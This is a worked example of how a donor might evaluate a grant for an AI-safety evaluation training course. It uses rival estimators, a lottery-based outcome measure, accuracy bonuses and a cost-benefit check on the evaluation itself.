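Suppose a donor is considering a $500,000 grant for a course that would teach 100 people to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The donor hires two estimators: a supporter who helps run a similar course, and a sceptic who runs a campaign group that competes for the donor's money. A chair, chosen at random from a list that both accept, settles questions of wording.

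Before anyone writes down an estimate, the three of them fix the rules:

- The unit is a year of full-time, paid AI safety research in the five years after the course, weighted for relevance, with no discount for time.
- The $500,000 includes the value of the staff's unpaid hours.
- The organisers select 200 qualified applicants and give out the 100 places by lottery.
- The chair decides which jobs count as safety research, without knowing who got a place.
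- People who can't be traced count as not doing safety research.

Each estimator then fills in the other inputs alone, and the chair publishes both versions on the day the donor decides.

| Disputed input | Supporter | Sceptic | Gap | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share in safety research after two years | 20 points (35% against 15%) | 4 points (20% against 16%) | 5 times | lottery results, 30 June 2029 |
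| Years of research per person gained | 4 | 2 | 2 times | second count, 30 June 2032 |
| Relevance of the research | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 times | no agreed test |
| Weighted research years per $1 million | 128 | 6.4 | 20 times | |

On a log scale, just over half of the twentyfold gap comes from the course's effect on careers, so the estimators should spend most of their time on that. They also predict whether the lottery's winners will be ahead by at least 10 points in June 2029. The supporter says 85% and the sceptic 15%. Each gets a fee of $4,000, plus up to $4,000 for accuracy, calculated with the formula above.

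Suppose that in June 2029, 25 of the winners and 17 of the losers are doing safety research. The difference is 8 points, so the supporter gets a bonus of $1,110 and the sceptic gets $3,910. Using this difference, the supporter's estimate falls from 128 to 51 and the sceptic's rises from 6.4 to 13, so the gap between them shrinks from twentyfold to fourfold. Chance could easily have moved the difference by 11 points in either direction, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to 19 points. Halving that margin would take data from four such courses.

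If the chair costs $4,000 and tracing the applicants costs $5,000, the whole procedure costs at most $25,000, or 5% of the grant. If it has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and a changed decision gains half the grant's value, the expected gain is also 5% of the grant, so the procedure would only just pay for itself. It would be worth more if donors to other courses also used the results.

The count in 2032 should settle how long people stay in research. The estimators may still differ by a factor of two on how relevant that research is, and a donor who wants to choose between 0.8 and 0.4 will have to read some of the research.
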